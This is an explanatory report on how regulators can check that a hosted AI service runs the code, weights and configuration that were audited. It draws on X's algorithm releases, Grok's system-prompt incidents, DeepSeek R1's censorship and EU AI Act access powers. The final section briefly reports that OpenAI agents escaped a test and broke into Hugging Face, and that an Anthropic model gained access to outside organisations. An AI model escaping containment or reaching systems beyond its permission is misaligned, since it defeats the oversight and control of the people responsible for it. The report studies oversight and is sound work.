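# Regulating AI services whose running code and weights cannot be inspected

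## What has to match: the audited version and the running version

Most chatbots and coding assistants, including ChatGPT, are hosted services. They run on the provider's machines and people reach them over a network, so users cannot see what happens between their request and the answer. A regulator who wants to know how such a service behaves can read source code that the provider has published, or send an auditor to examine the model. Either way, the regulator learns about a copy, and examining that copy more carefully will not show whether it is the one answering the public.

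The audited version is the exact code, model and settings that an auditor examined. The running version is whatever answers users at a given moment. The two can differ by accident, because the provider is secretly cutting costs, or because it wants to deceive the auditor. A check that catches accidental differences may fail against a provider who expects it.

### What answers a request

The core of the service is the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) set during training. A program has to load the weights, use them to calculate a probability for each possible next word in a text, pick a word, and repeat the process. Sampling settings control how the program picks. For instance, a higher "temperature" makes it pick unlikely words more often.

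The serving configuration is everything around the model's weights that shapes the answers, including the numerical precision of the arithmetic. Providers usually place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's text. Filters block or rewrite requests and answers, and a router decides which of several models handles a request. Many services also look up documents and add them to the model's input, or let the model call tools such as a search engine.

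The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters and the architecture needed to use them. This definition excludes the system prompt, the temperature and the document store, and it includes a filter only in some cases. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act similarly treats a model as a component that needs others, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system.

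Most of what can change after an audit is in the system around the model. Engineers see this as an advantage. The 2026 paper *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* recommends filters partly because operators can update them without changing the model. Operators can update tools and document stores in the same way. This is a problem for an auditor who has examined only the model, because the audit does not cover those parts.

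Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, showed how much a change outside a model's weights can affect a chatbot's behavior. In July 2025 it began praising Hitler in public posts. The company's apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, "independent of the underlying language model", that stayed live for 16 hours. According to the statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the update added instructions, including one to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. Inspecting the weights would not have revealed the change. xAI then published the new system prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, but outsiders could not tell whether the bot was using it.

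A provider does not always own the model it uses. In October 2026, Musk said that a product called Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and models from Midjourney and Suno (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). An inspector with full access to such a provider's own files might still never see the weights behind a given answer.

### What an outsider can see

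Anyone can read and reuse the program code of an open-source service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, whether or not the developer has released the training data and code. A closed service releases neither its code nor its weights. These labels describe which files are public, which reveals little about what a company runs on its servers. If a company downloads an open-weight model and sells access to it, its customers see only the answers, as customers of a closed service do. Their one advantage is that they can compare those answers with the answers from a public copy of the model.

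A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Two people who compute the same hash from their copies of some weights can be confident that the copies are identical. The user of a hosted service can't make this check because they receive only the model's answers, not the file containing its weights.

Someone with access to a model's weights can run it on any input and examine the numbers inside it as it works. Without that access, a tester has to rely on black-box tests, which use only the service's inputs and outputs. Some services return more than text, such as the probability the model gave to each word and its closest alternatives, which is much richer evidence. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared providers as of March 2025 and found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the top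 20 candidates, while Anthropic returned none. Providers can also withdraw this data. Several large ones removed or restricted a related feature after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full probabilities.

Asking a service which model it runs reveals little. When Cai and colleagues gave three models from other developers a system prompt saying they were Meta's LLaMA, identification by name became much less accurate. Without that prompt, the models still gave only their model family and developer. Questions about size or numerical precision had a success rate below 5%.

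### From source code to answer

Programmers write source code as text, and a build turns it into a program file that a machine can execute. The provider copies the file to its servers, starts it, and loads the weights and settings, and the servers begin to answer requests. At any of these steps, the running version can stop matching the published code, even if the public repository (such as the one for the social network X's recommendation algorithm) hasn't changed.

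A program file does not show which source code it was built from, so a provider or an intruder could add private code before the build. Early in 2026, attackers broke into the build system of LiteLLM, software that connects applications to AI models, and published a release that stole users' credentials. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a compromised build system can still issue valid signatures, because it is still the legitimate system. For ordinary software, the remedy is reproducible builds. Anyone who repeats the compilation gets an identical file, so a different hash exposes the tampering.

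Weights have no equivalent, because two training runs that follow the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. Nobody can therefore verify a model by retraining it from its published recipe and comparing hashes. The hash of a weight file authenticates the file but, as Cesarano and Monperrus put it, "reveals nothing about the process that produced it".

The model running on the server can also differ from the audited one. Operators commonly route a share of their traffic to a new version while they test it, and the same kind of routing rule can move the public to a different model without changing any stored file. Providers also quantize weights, storing them at lower precision to save memory, and serve the result under the original name. Remote attestation, in which a processor signs a statement of which software it has loaded, addresses this part of the problem.

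A service can run the right weights and still give wrong answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how traffic was balanced. Another came from a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, and could make the system drop the most probable next word. The model's name stayed the same throughout. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, and the first fix came a month after the misrouting began.

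Anthropic had complete access and a strong incentive to find the fault. An outside inspector would be less likely to find it. At a rate of 0.8%, an inspector sending 100 independent requests has about a 55% chance of reaching the wrong kind of server at least once, and must then recognise that the answer is slightly worse. Anthropic's routing also tended to keep a user on the same server, so requests from one account would not have been independent, and the inspector would have learned much less from 100 of them than from 100 sent from different accounts.

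### A chatbot with seven parts

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot to answer questions about medicines. It consists of weights, a serving program, a system prompt, sampling settings, a filter, a router and a store of leaflets that the service searches before it answers. The company has published the weights and the source code of the serving program, and an auditor has examined both and found nothing wrong. The company could still make the following changes to the service without altering anything it published.

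| Part | Change | What it does to users |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A new line favours the chain's own brand | They get advice that leans towards a sale |
| Sampling settings | A higher temperature | Answers vary more from one asking to the next, and wrong doses turn up more often |
| Filter | A stricter threshold | They meet refusals of harmless questions |
| Router | A third of night-time requests go to a cheaper model | Some of them get worse answers, at some hours |
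| Leaflet store | An old set replaces the current one | They read out-of-date doses, accurately quoted |
| Weights | The servers load a low-precision copy | Most answers stay the same; a few borderline ones change |
| Serving program | The build includes a private patch that stores conversations | They notice nothing and lose their privacy |

The last two rows concern the published parts. Publication fixes what the public can read, and leaves the company free to run something else.

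Several rows have real examples. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced complaints about the company's coding assistant to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that capped the length of replies. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, so two groups of customers got different services from the same weights.

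When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its documentation disclosed that the service would detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness on them without notifying the user (Willison, 2026). After an outcry, the company made the intervention visible by openly sending flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards also caught harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

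### Identity, adequacy and persistence

An inspector of the pharmacy's chatbot has to answer three questions and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The identity question is whether the running version is the audited one. A strict reading requires every file and setting to match, which may be more than anyone wants, since providers have good reasons to adjust settings. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "deployment contract", in which the provider names a model and a finite list of permitted configurations, and is honest if it serves that model in one of those configurations throughout an audit. Without such a list, a test can easily blame the wrong provider. In the paper's experiments with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, three permitted configurations moved a coding agent's behaviour further from the default (median separations of 4.6 to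 13.5 on a standardised scale) than three alterations of the weights did (1.7 to 3.1). An inspector who looked only for large differences would have accused the honest provider and passed the one that had altered the weights. The deployment contract does not obviously fit a service that switches configuration from one message to the next.

An audit is adequate if it established enough about the system's behaviour. Confirming that the running version matches the audited one is worth little if the audit was poor. Anthropic tested its length-limiting line for several weeks and saw no regressions, but scores fell by 3% on one of a broader set of evaluations run after the complaints. The company knew exactly which version it was running but had not measured the right thing. An audit can also cover too little of the system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) criticises evaluation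 before release because deployed systems embed several models in larger pipelines. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of an app called AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that parts they had added led the model to produce the material. An audit of the model alone would not have covered those parts.

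Persistence is whether the running version continues to match the audited one. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT announced a test of a system that could switch emotionally sensitive conversations to a different model, message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI later removed the router for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, which also ended the routing of people in distress for those users. If an auditor had approved the service because of that safeguard, the approval would have stopped being justified when the safeguard was removed. Smaller changes are easier to overlook. For example, *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) documents a model whose declared input limit rose from 1,048,576 tokens (words or pieces of words) in preview to 1,310,720 in production.

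*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a log that links the approved version to a particular deployment, with its prompts, settings and filters, and records who can change them. The log can help catch careless mistakes, but if a provider is willing to falsify it, it needs support from something the provider does not control.

### Three senses of reach

People who say that a service is within a regulator's reach may mean that the regulator has the legal power to inspect it, for example by ordering the pharmacy chain to hand over its system prompt or admit an inspector. They may mean that there is a technical way to establish what the servers are running. Or they may mean that the regulator has a remedy that doesn't require inspection, such as a fine for dangerous advice, whatever the cause.

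Having one of these does not guarantee the others. An inspector with a court order can obtain a complete set of files but have no way to show that the servers are running them. Any customer can run a black-box test without legal power, but may then be unable to make the provider explain the result.

Remedies that need no inspection avoid the matching problem, but they do less about problems that users cannot see. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the collection and processing of personal data, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues note that the disputed data may already have been embedded in the model, which the disclosures did not change. In the pharmacy's case, a fine would work fairly well against out-of-date doses, because a patient or a doctor can see that a dose is wrong. It would do much less about the patch that stores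 conversations, because the patch does not change the answers.

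## What a published repository or weight file proves

Most releases of code or weights come with no evidence that the company's service uses them. A reader has to work out which parts of the service the files cover, what the company withheld, and whether there is any evidence that the live servers run those files.

The fullest example is X, formerly Twitter, which has published code behind its "For You" feed several times. Outsiders have examined the releases. The system it published in January 2026 ranks posts with a model adapted from Grok, so it raises many of the same problems as a chatbot's code would.

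### X's ranking code in 2023

The feed's software gathers candidate posts, and a model estimates how likely the user is to like each one, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a scoring factor, which sets how much that action counts, and adds up the results:

score = Σ (scoring factor × probability of the action)

Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top of the feed. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) reports that a like then counted half as much as a repost, and a reply 27 times as much. Suppose a joke has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while a provocation has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. The joke scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 27 = 0.32, and the provocation ranks higher with 0.83. If likes and replies counted equally, the joke would come first, with 0.11 to the provocation's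 0.07. Someone who has the formula without the factors can't tell which post will rank higher.

Twitter published the code on 31 March 2023. Messing, a researcher at New York University, called it "highly redacted". The release included the main steps but left out the trained models, the data, many of the parameters and much of the code for handling posts that break the rules. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that Twitter could not release the models or their training data without violating users' privacy. He also pointed out that the scoring factors weren't in the code. Twitter changed them often and stored them elsewhere, so it had to publish them separately, and it had already revised the published values once by the time he wrote.

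The published code showed that Twitter multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four. It also showed that Twitter kept statistics on how its changes affected Musk's account and the accounts on lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans. Twitter soon deleted the code for those statistics from the repository, but outsiders could not tell whether it had also deleted that code from its servers.

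Readers also misread the published code. A rumour spread that Twitter was demoting posts about Ukraine, and Messing traced it to code for Spaces, the site's audio chat rooms. Others announced that they had found the ranking parameters, but these belonged to a search tool. A line of code in a repository may control a different product or nothing at all, so a reader has to check what calls it before drawing conclusions.

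Twitter had meanwhile raised the price of its data to about $500,000 a year, and outside researchers would need that data to test the feed. CSMaP, the university centre where Messing works, called the combination "transparency theater".

### The Grok-based system of January 2026

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish, within seven days, all the code that determines which posts and advertisements X recommends, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed. X published a release on 20 January. PPC Land (2026) found no documentation in it of how X ranks advertisements, no training data, no trained model and no values for the scoring factors. X had uploaded everything in one batch, so the release had no history showing how the system had developed.

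The new design also made the code less informative. X said that it had removed every hand-written feature and most rules of thumb, and that a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) now predicts 15 kinds of reaction from a user's past activity. In 2023 a reader could find a subscriber boost written in the code as a multiplication, but a preference that the model has learned from data does not appear there. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argued that any tilt towards angry or far-right content would now be in the model, because such content attracts reactions and the model learns from reactions. That is plausible, but nobody could test it on a release without the model.

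X said it had left out the scoring factors "for security reasons". The usual, reasonable worry is that people will use such numbers to promote their own posts. But X had published the equivalent numbers in 2023, and Narayanan argued then that platforms can detect gaming and design against it.

Musk defended the release by arguing that partial openness was better than none. He called the algorithm "dumb" and wrote that "at least you can see us struggle to make it better in real-time". Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) acknowledges that no other large social network had published comparable code. The researchers Engadget interviewed objected mainly to the impression the release gave. John Thickstun of Cornell said that the release offered "a pretense that they're being transparent" and that nobody could really use it for auditing.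 Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model the code needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever the surrounding code does.

The researchers are right on the narrow question of auditing. An auditor checking whether X favours some accounts needs to enter posts and see the resulting rankings, and the January files did not allow that.

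### Later updates, and a promise to let reviewers in

According to the repository's notes (X, 2026), X's update of 15 May added code for placing advertisements, code for classifying posts, and a small trained model called "mini Phoenix", which let outsiders run the whole ranking process for the first time. The model has two layers, whereas large language models have dozens. It shows how the parts fit together, but its rankings are not evidence of what the full system would do. The notes still gave the scoring formula without its values. Releases had also fallen behind the monthly schedule. A copy of the repository made after the May update contains three sets of changes, while a release every four weeks would have produced five by then.

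In July Musk promised that X would publish its entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review, and would invite outside reviewers to examine the running system and confirm that it uses the published code (Hutchinson 2026, *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*). The second promise matters more for a regulator because it is the only one in this history that addresses whether the servers run the published code.

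The 13 August release was the most substantial so far, though it did not include the entire codebase. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that it contained the code that filters posts and the working scoring factors, including one that makes copying a post's link worth 40 times as much as a like. X had withheld this kind of number in January, citing security. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* adds that parts of the system, including scoring and ranking, can run outside X, and that some unnamed researchers saw the code before its release. Seeing the code early is not the same as examining the servers, and it doesn't fulfil Musk's promise about reviewers.

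X also began testing a tool that gives users a file of the labels the company has put on their accounts or posts, some of which limit how many people see those accounts or posts. The company said it wanted people "to be able to answer for themselves" whether a platform was limiting their reach. Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) notes that the test covered a random group of accounts at least a year old, and that extracting useful information from the file takes some work. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) criticizes the file for containing mostly aggregate statistics.

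The tool can still help an inspector find contradictions. X controls both the published code and the user's file, so agreement between them would prove little. But the code implies that a certain label will keep a post out of strangers' feeds. If a user's file shows that label and the post still appears in strangers' feeds, something in the code or the file is wrong, and X would find that hard to explain.

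### Incomplete, or not what runs

Critics of these releases tend to conflate the complaint that X left things out with the complaint that the published code is not the code that runs. The two complaints call for different evidence and remedies. A regulator can fix an omission by demanding the missing file, but demanding more files does not help if the published ones differ from those in use.

There is very strong evidence that the releases were incomplete, much of it from X's own notes, but almost none that X published false code. Messing wrote in 2023 that he saw nothing to suggest that the published parts weren't authentic. He based this on reading the code, not on comparing it with what ran on X's servers, but the content supports him. A company inventing code for show would be unlikely to include a label for its owner's posts and then publicly delete it after people laughed at it.

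The evidence does support a milder concern, that the published code differs from the code X runs. X described the January code as "representative of the model used internally with the exception of specific scaling optimizations". X thereby admitted that the two versions differ, and there is only its word that the differences don't matter. Leibniz-HBI, a media research institute in Hamburg, considered it likely in its summary that the feed uses a specialised model and not the Grok model that xAI had published. Published code also goes out of date. Musk had promised regular updates to the 2023 code, but they did not follow, so anyone who relied on that repository in late 2025 was studying a system that X was about to replace or had already replaced.

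A release like this is much better evidence against a company than for it. Readers who found the subscriber boost could believe it, since Twitter had no reason to make it up. Jonathan Stray, a researcher whom Messing cites, suggested that the boost might require Twitter to label subscribers' posts as advertisements under American consumer law. Failing to find a boost for some other group would have shown very little, because it could have been in a withheld model, a settings file, or code that Twitter never uploaded. A regulator can therefore use a repository as evidence of wrongdoing, but should be slow to drop a case because the repository shows none.

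### Grok's published prompts

The gap between what was published and what ran is easier to see with Grok's system prompt. Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X, and for some hours the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and other subjects. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI said the change was unauthorised and had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and did so.

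The antisemitic posts came two months later. xAI quoted the instructions it blamed for them, including a line telling the bot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison looked for that line in the history of the published prompts and did not find it. xAI was copying prompts to the repository by hand and may have fallen behind. Or the line may have come from the code upstream of the bot that xAI blamed, which the repository may never have covered. Either way, someone who had read every published prompt would not have known about the instruction until xAI disclosed it.

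Willison suggested that the repository should update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. That would prevent forgotten updates, but a company could still hide an instruction, because it would control the automatic process and could add text somewhere the process doesn't reach.

A published prompt shows what the company is willing to be seen telling its model. Outsiders can criticise the wording and test whether the bot follows it. If the prompt includes an instruction to present several sides of a dispute and the bot never does, they can ask why. But a published prompt can't show that the servers place that text, and nothing else, ahead of a given user's message.

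Asking the bot for its prompt is a poor check. When a user tried this on Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the chatbot, it said it could not show the prompt. Willison first thought it was hiding the prompt, then reported that the cause might be a display fault. Another user did get a prompt from it, but Grok 4 Heavy can search the web, and Willison noted that it might have found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4. Once a company has published a prompt, a bot that recites it may be copying the published text.

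### DeepSeek's weights and DeepSeek's app

Outsiders can learn more from published weights, because anyone with enough hardware can run them and see what they do. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and also offers R1 through its own app. Users soon noticed that the app avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. The avoidance could come from the weights or from the software around them, and researchers could test the weights separately because they were public.

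Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that R1's censorship is built into its weights. They collected questions on sensitive Chinese topics from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, and dropped any that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe or harmful, so that ordinary safety refusals would not count. They then kept only the questions that R1 censored, about 10,030, so that total doesn't measure how often R1 censors in general. R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government in 97.3% of these cases and refused outright in the other 2.7%, so an inspector who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

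DeepSeek's app adds server-side filters to the censorship trained into R1. *Six misconceptions about large language models*, an August 2026 paper that uses R1 as a case study, describes these filters as watching both questions and answers, and interrupting or overwriting an answer on a forbidden subject. A person running the downloaded weights at home would encounter the trained-in censorship but not the filters.

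These studies do not establish how much of the app's censorship comes from the filters. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) took the 99 most frequently censored topics and found that R1's reasoning contained more sensitive keywords than its final answers in nearly every case. Reasoning is often longer than the answer, so some gap would appear on any topic, and the paper allows that either a filter or a trained habit could be the cause. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used DeepSeek's programming interface as a stand-in for its web chatbot because informal trials suggested that the two behaved alike. This similarity is hard to reconcile with the account of filters in the app, unless the filters cover both routes or the trials did not trigger them. DeepSeek also runs the programming interface, so the comparison does not involve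 the downloadable weights.

Researchers could measure the difference directly with a simple test, putting the same questions, many times each, to the downloaded weights and to the app on the same day. If the weights censored 60 questions in 100 and the app censored 80, the extra 20 would come from something in the service other than the published weights as the researchers ran them. It might be a filter, a system prompt, or a newer set of weights under the same name, and the researchers would need further evidence to say which. An answer that appears on the screen and then vanishes would point to a filter.

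With a closed model, outsiders could not make even this first division, because they would have only the app.

### Licences that require source code

Some software licences require the operator of a service to share its code. The best known is the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL). Under the ordinary GNU General Public License, anyone who gives out copies of a program must also provide the source code. A company that only runs the program on its own servers gives out no copies, so it doesn't have to provide the source. Under section 13 of the AGPL, an operator that modifies a program and lets people use it over a network must offer those users the source code of the modified version free of charge.

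The duty in section 13 applies only to operators who modify the program. It covers the program's source code, but it is doubtful that this includes the weights the program loads, let alone a system prompt or filter thresholds. It also doesn't bind the copyright owner, who needs no licence to use its own work. Twitter put its 2023 code under the AGPL, which restricted other companies running a modified copy but not Twitter itself. The 2026 code is under the Apache licence, which imposes no such duty.

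Even where the duty applies in full, compliance does not prove what code the service runs. The operator chooses which source files to hand over, and users of a hosted service have no program file to check them against, so even a reproducible build would not help. An operator that added code to log conversations could leave that code out of the files it hands over, and they would still compile and work.

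If a leak or a former employee reveals code missing from the published repository, the operator would have broken its licence and could face a claim from the copyright owner. This risk gives honest companies a reason to keep careful records and dishonest ones a reason to comply. But the copyright owner has to bring the case, and may have little interest in doing so.

### What open weights do give

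When a company sells access to someone else's open-weight model, a regulator can test whether the company is really running that model by downloading it, running it, and comparing its answers with the company's. The comparison must be statistical because a model's answers normally vary from one run to the next, and an honest host may use different numerical precision.

A developer also cannot alter files that a regulator has already downloaded, though it can change its own service at any time.

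Published weights also let a regulator study the model without asking anyone. A developer that grants access to a closed model knows who is testing it and can often see the questions. A regulator that runs its own copy can keep its questions private, so nobody can prepare the answers. It can also run experiments that a hosted service would not allow. Naseh and colleagues' method for getting around R1's censorship on a local copy worked on about 97.9% of their samples. *Six misconceptions about large language models* reports that other groups edited the weights to remove the censorship while largely preserving the model's performance. Experiments like these can show whether a behaviour is shallow or runs through the whole model.

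None of this shows which services use the weights. X's mini Phoenix is less useful as a reference copy because the live feed presumably relies on a larger model and certainly relies on each user's private history. A mismatch between the small model's rankings and the feed would therefore not be evidence of anything.

### A checklist for judging a release

1. Which parts of the service does the release cover? List the parts before opening the files, including prompts, filters and routing, and mark each as published, withheld or not mentioned. Start with the ones that the company doesn't mention.
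2. Are the deciding values there? Scoring factors, thresholds and prompts often live outside the code, and the code can look complete without them.
3. Does it run on someone else's machine? If it needs a model or data that the company kept, nobody outside can reproduce a single result.
4. Is it the production version? Look for words such as "mini", "representative" and "simplified", and ask for a list of the differences.
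5. Do the dates fit? Compare the history of the files with known changes to the service. If the company has announced a change or apologised for one, and the files show no trace of it, the two have come apart.
6. How do the files get into the repository? An automatic copy from the system that deploys the service goes out of date less easily than one that an employee has to remember.
7. Does the release predict anything that outsiders can check? Try the prediction on the live service, from accounts that the company can't connect to the inspector.
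8. Has anyone independent compared the files with the servers? Find out who chose the reviewers, which machines they examined and on what date, and whether they could publish an unfavourable result.

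## Which laws let an authority see the code, the weights or the live system

Musk has promised to let reviewers examine X's running system, but he decides whether and when that happens. Regulators in the EU and the UK have legal powers to demand such access instead of waiting for a company to offer it. The strongest of these powers took effect only in August 2026, and regulators have so far used them mainly to request documents.

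| Power | Who may use it, and on whom | What it opens | Largest penalty for refusing | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | European Commission, on providers of general-purpose models | Documents and information | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Requests to more than 30 companies |
| AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission, on the same providers | The model, including weights and hosting machines | €15 million or 3% of turnover | None announced |
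| AI Act, Article 74(13) | National authorities, on providers of high-risk systems | Source code | €15 million or 3% of turnover | None possible until December 2027 |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 67, 69 and 72 | European Commission, on the largest platforms and search engines | Documents, explanations, databases, algorithms, premises | 1% of turnover, plus daily payments | X, January 2025 |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Ofcom, on the online services it regulates | Information, live demonstrations, tests, premises | £18 million or 10% of revenue, and prison for some offences | Many information requests |

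The percentages refer to yearly worldwide turnover or revenue. Where the table gives two figures, the higher one applies to a large company.

### The AI Act's power to evaluate a model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a model's provider, and Article 92 lets it examine the model.

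The European Commission's *Article 92* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may check whether a provider is meeting its duties, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

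To check compliance, the Commission can request access to a model only after it has asked the provider questions and found the answers insufficient. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first tool of choice, with formal powers kept for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Its strongest measures are requiring a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

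### What an access order can include

Article 92 mentions programming interfaces, source code and other "appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides the detail. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

Under Article 2 of that regulation, the Commission may ask for source code, weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also ask to inspect and change the state of the system during an interaction. This would presumably let an inspector see the text the service has placed before a question, remove it, and ask the question again. The access may be as broad as that of the provider's employees, and the list of what the Commission may ask for is open-ended.

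The provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so a provider can't comply by offering an interface too slow to test properly.

The Commission may also require the provider to disable any logging that could track its access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This keeps the inspector's questions private. But the same logs may record which server and which version of the model answered each question, which an inspector needs to know to establish a match. Having the provider write those logs to storage that the Commission controls would often be better than having it write none.

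### No method for proving the match

The regulation doesn't state how to prove that the model the Commission examines is the model the public uses. A provider could set up separate servers for the evaluation, load the documented weights, and give the inspectors every privilege its engineers have. It would then have supplied code, weights, infrastructure and system state, but the inspectors would have learned nothing about the servers that handle the public's requests.

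Two of the formal provisions relate to the problem but don't solve it. Providers must sign the documents they transmit with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equal to a handwritten one. The signature shows who sent a document and that nobody has altered it since, so the provider can't later disown it, but it doesn't show what the servers load. The regulation also allows for real-time information through programming interfaces, with the Commission setting the method and duration. A live feed could help an inspector notice changes after an audit, but the provider's own systems would generate it.

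The Commission could fill the gap case by case, because its decision sets the conditions of access. It could ask for hashes of the weights on live servers that inspectors choose, or for remote attestations where the hardware can issue them. The text seems to permit such conditions, so long as the access is appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, but doesn't require them. A provider could also fairly ask what technical standard it has to meet.

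Until then, the law mostly serves to deter cheating. The Commission can fine a provider that answers a formal request with incorrect or misleading information, and a provider that shows inspectors a substitute has arguably failed to give access to the model at all. The Commission has five years from the day the conduct stops to impose the fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. It can also reopen a case that it closed based on misleading information. A company that cheats therefore has to rely on its staff keeping quiet for years. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers.

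Another difficulty is what counts as a model. In its questions and answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission says that different stages of development "do not constitute different models". This is sensible for assigning duties, since a company would otherwise have a new model to document after every round of training. But it means that one legal model can include several sets of weights that behave differently, and an access decision that names only the model would let the provider choose which set to disclose. In September, the Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

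Article 92 also covers only models, not the systems built around them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act that Cooley (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, partly closes this gap. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), it extends the AI Office's oversight to certain systems, including ones built on general-purpose models and embedded in large platforms and search engines. Grok on X seems likely to be covered. However, the employee-level access in the Implementing Regulation applies only to evaluations of models.

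### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found them more complicated than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duty to assess and reduce those risks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

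Most of those companies appear to have received questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that only some developers of the most advanced models had received the security questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with others (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The replies are each company's own account of its practices. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a further request, and can fine the company if it ignores that one too.

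Virkkunen did not name the companies at first, but in October she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The requests to the two American companies followed two incidents in the summer. OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Article 92 requires the Office to have tried a formal request before it evaluates compliance, so that finding alone does not permit an evaluation.

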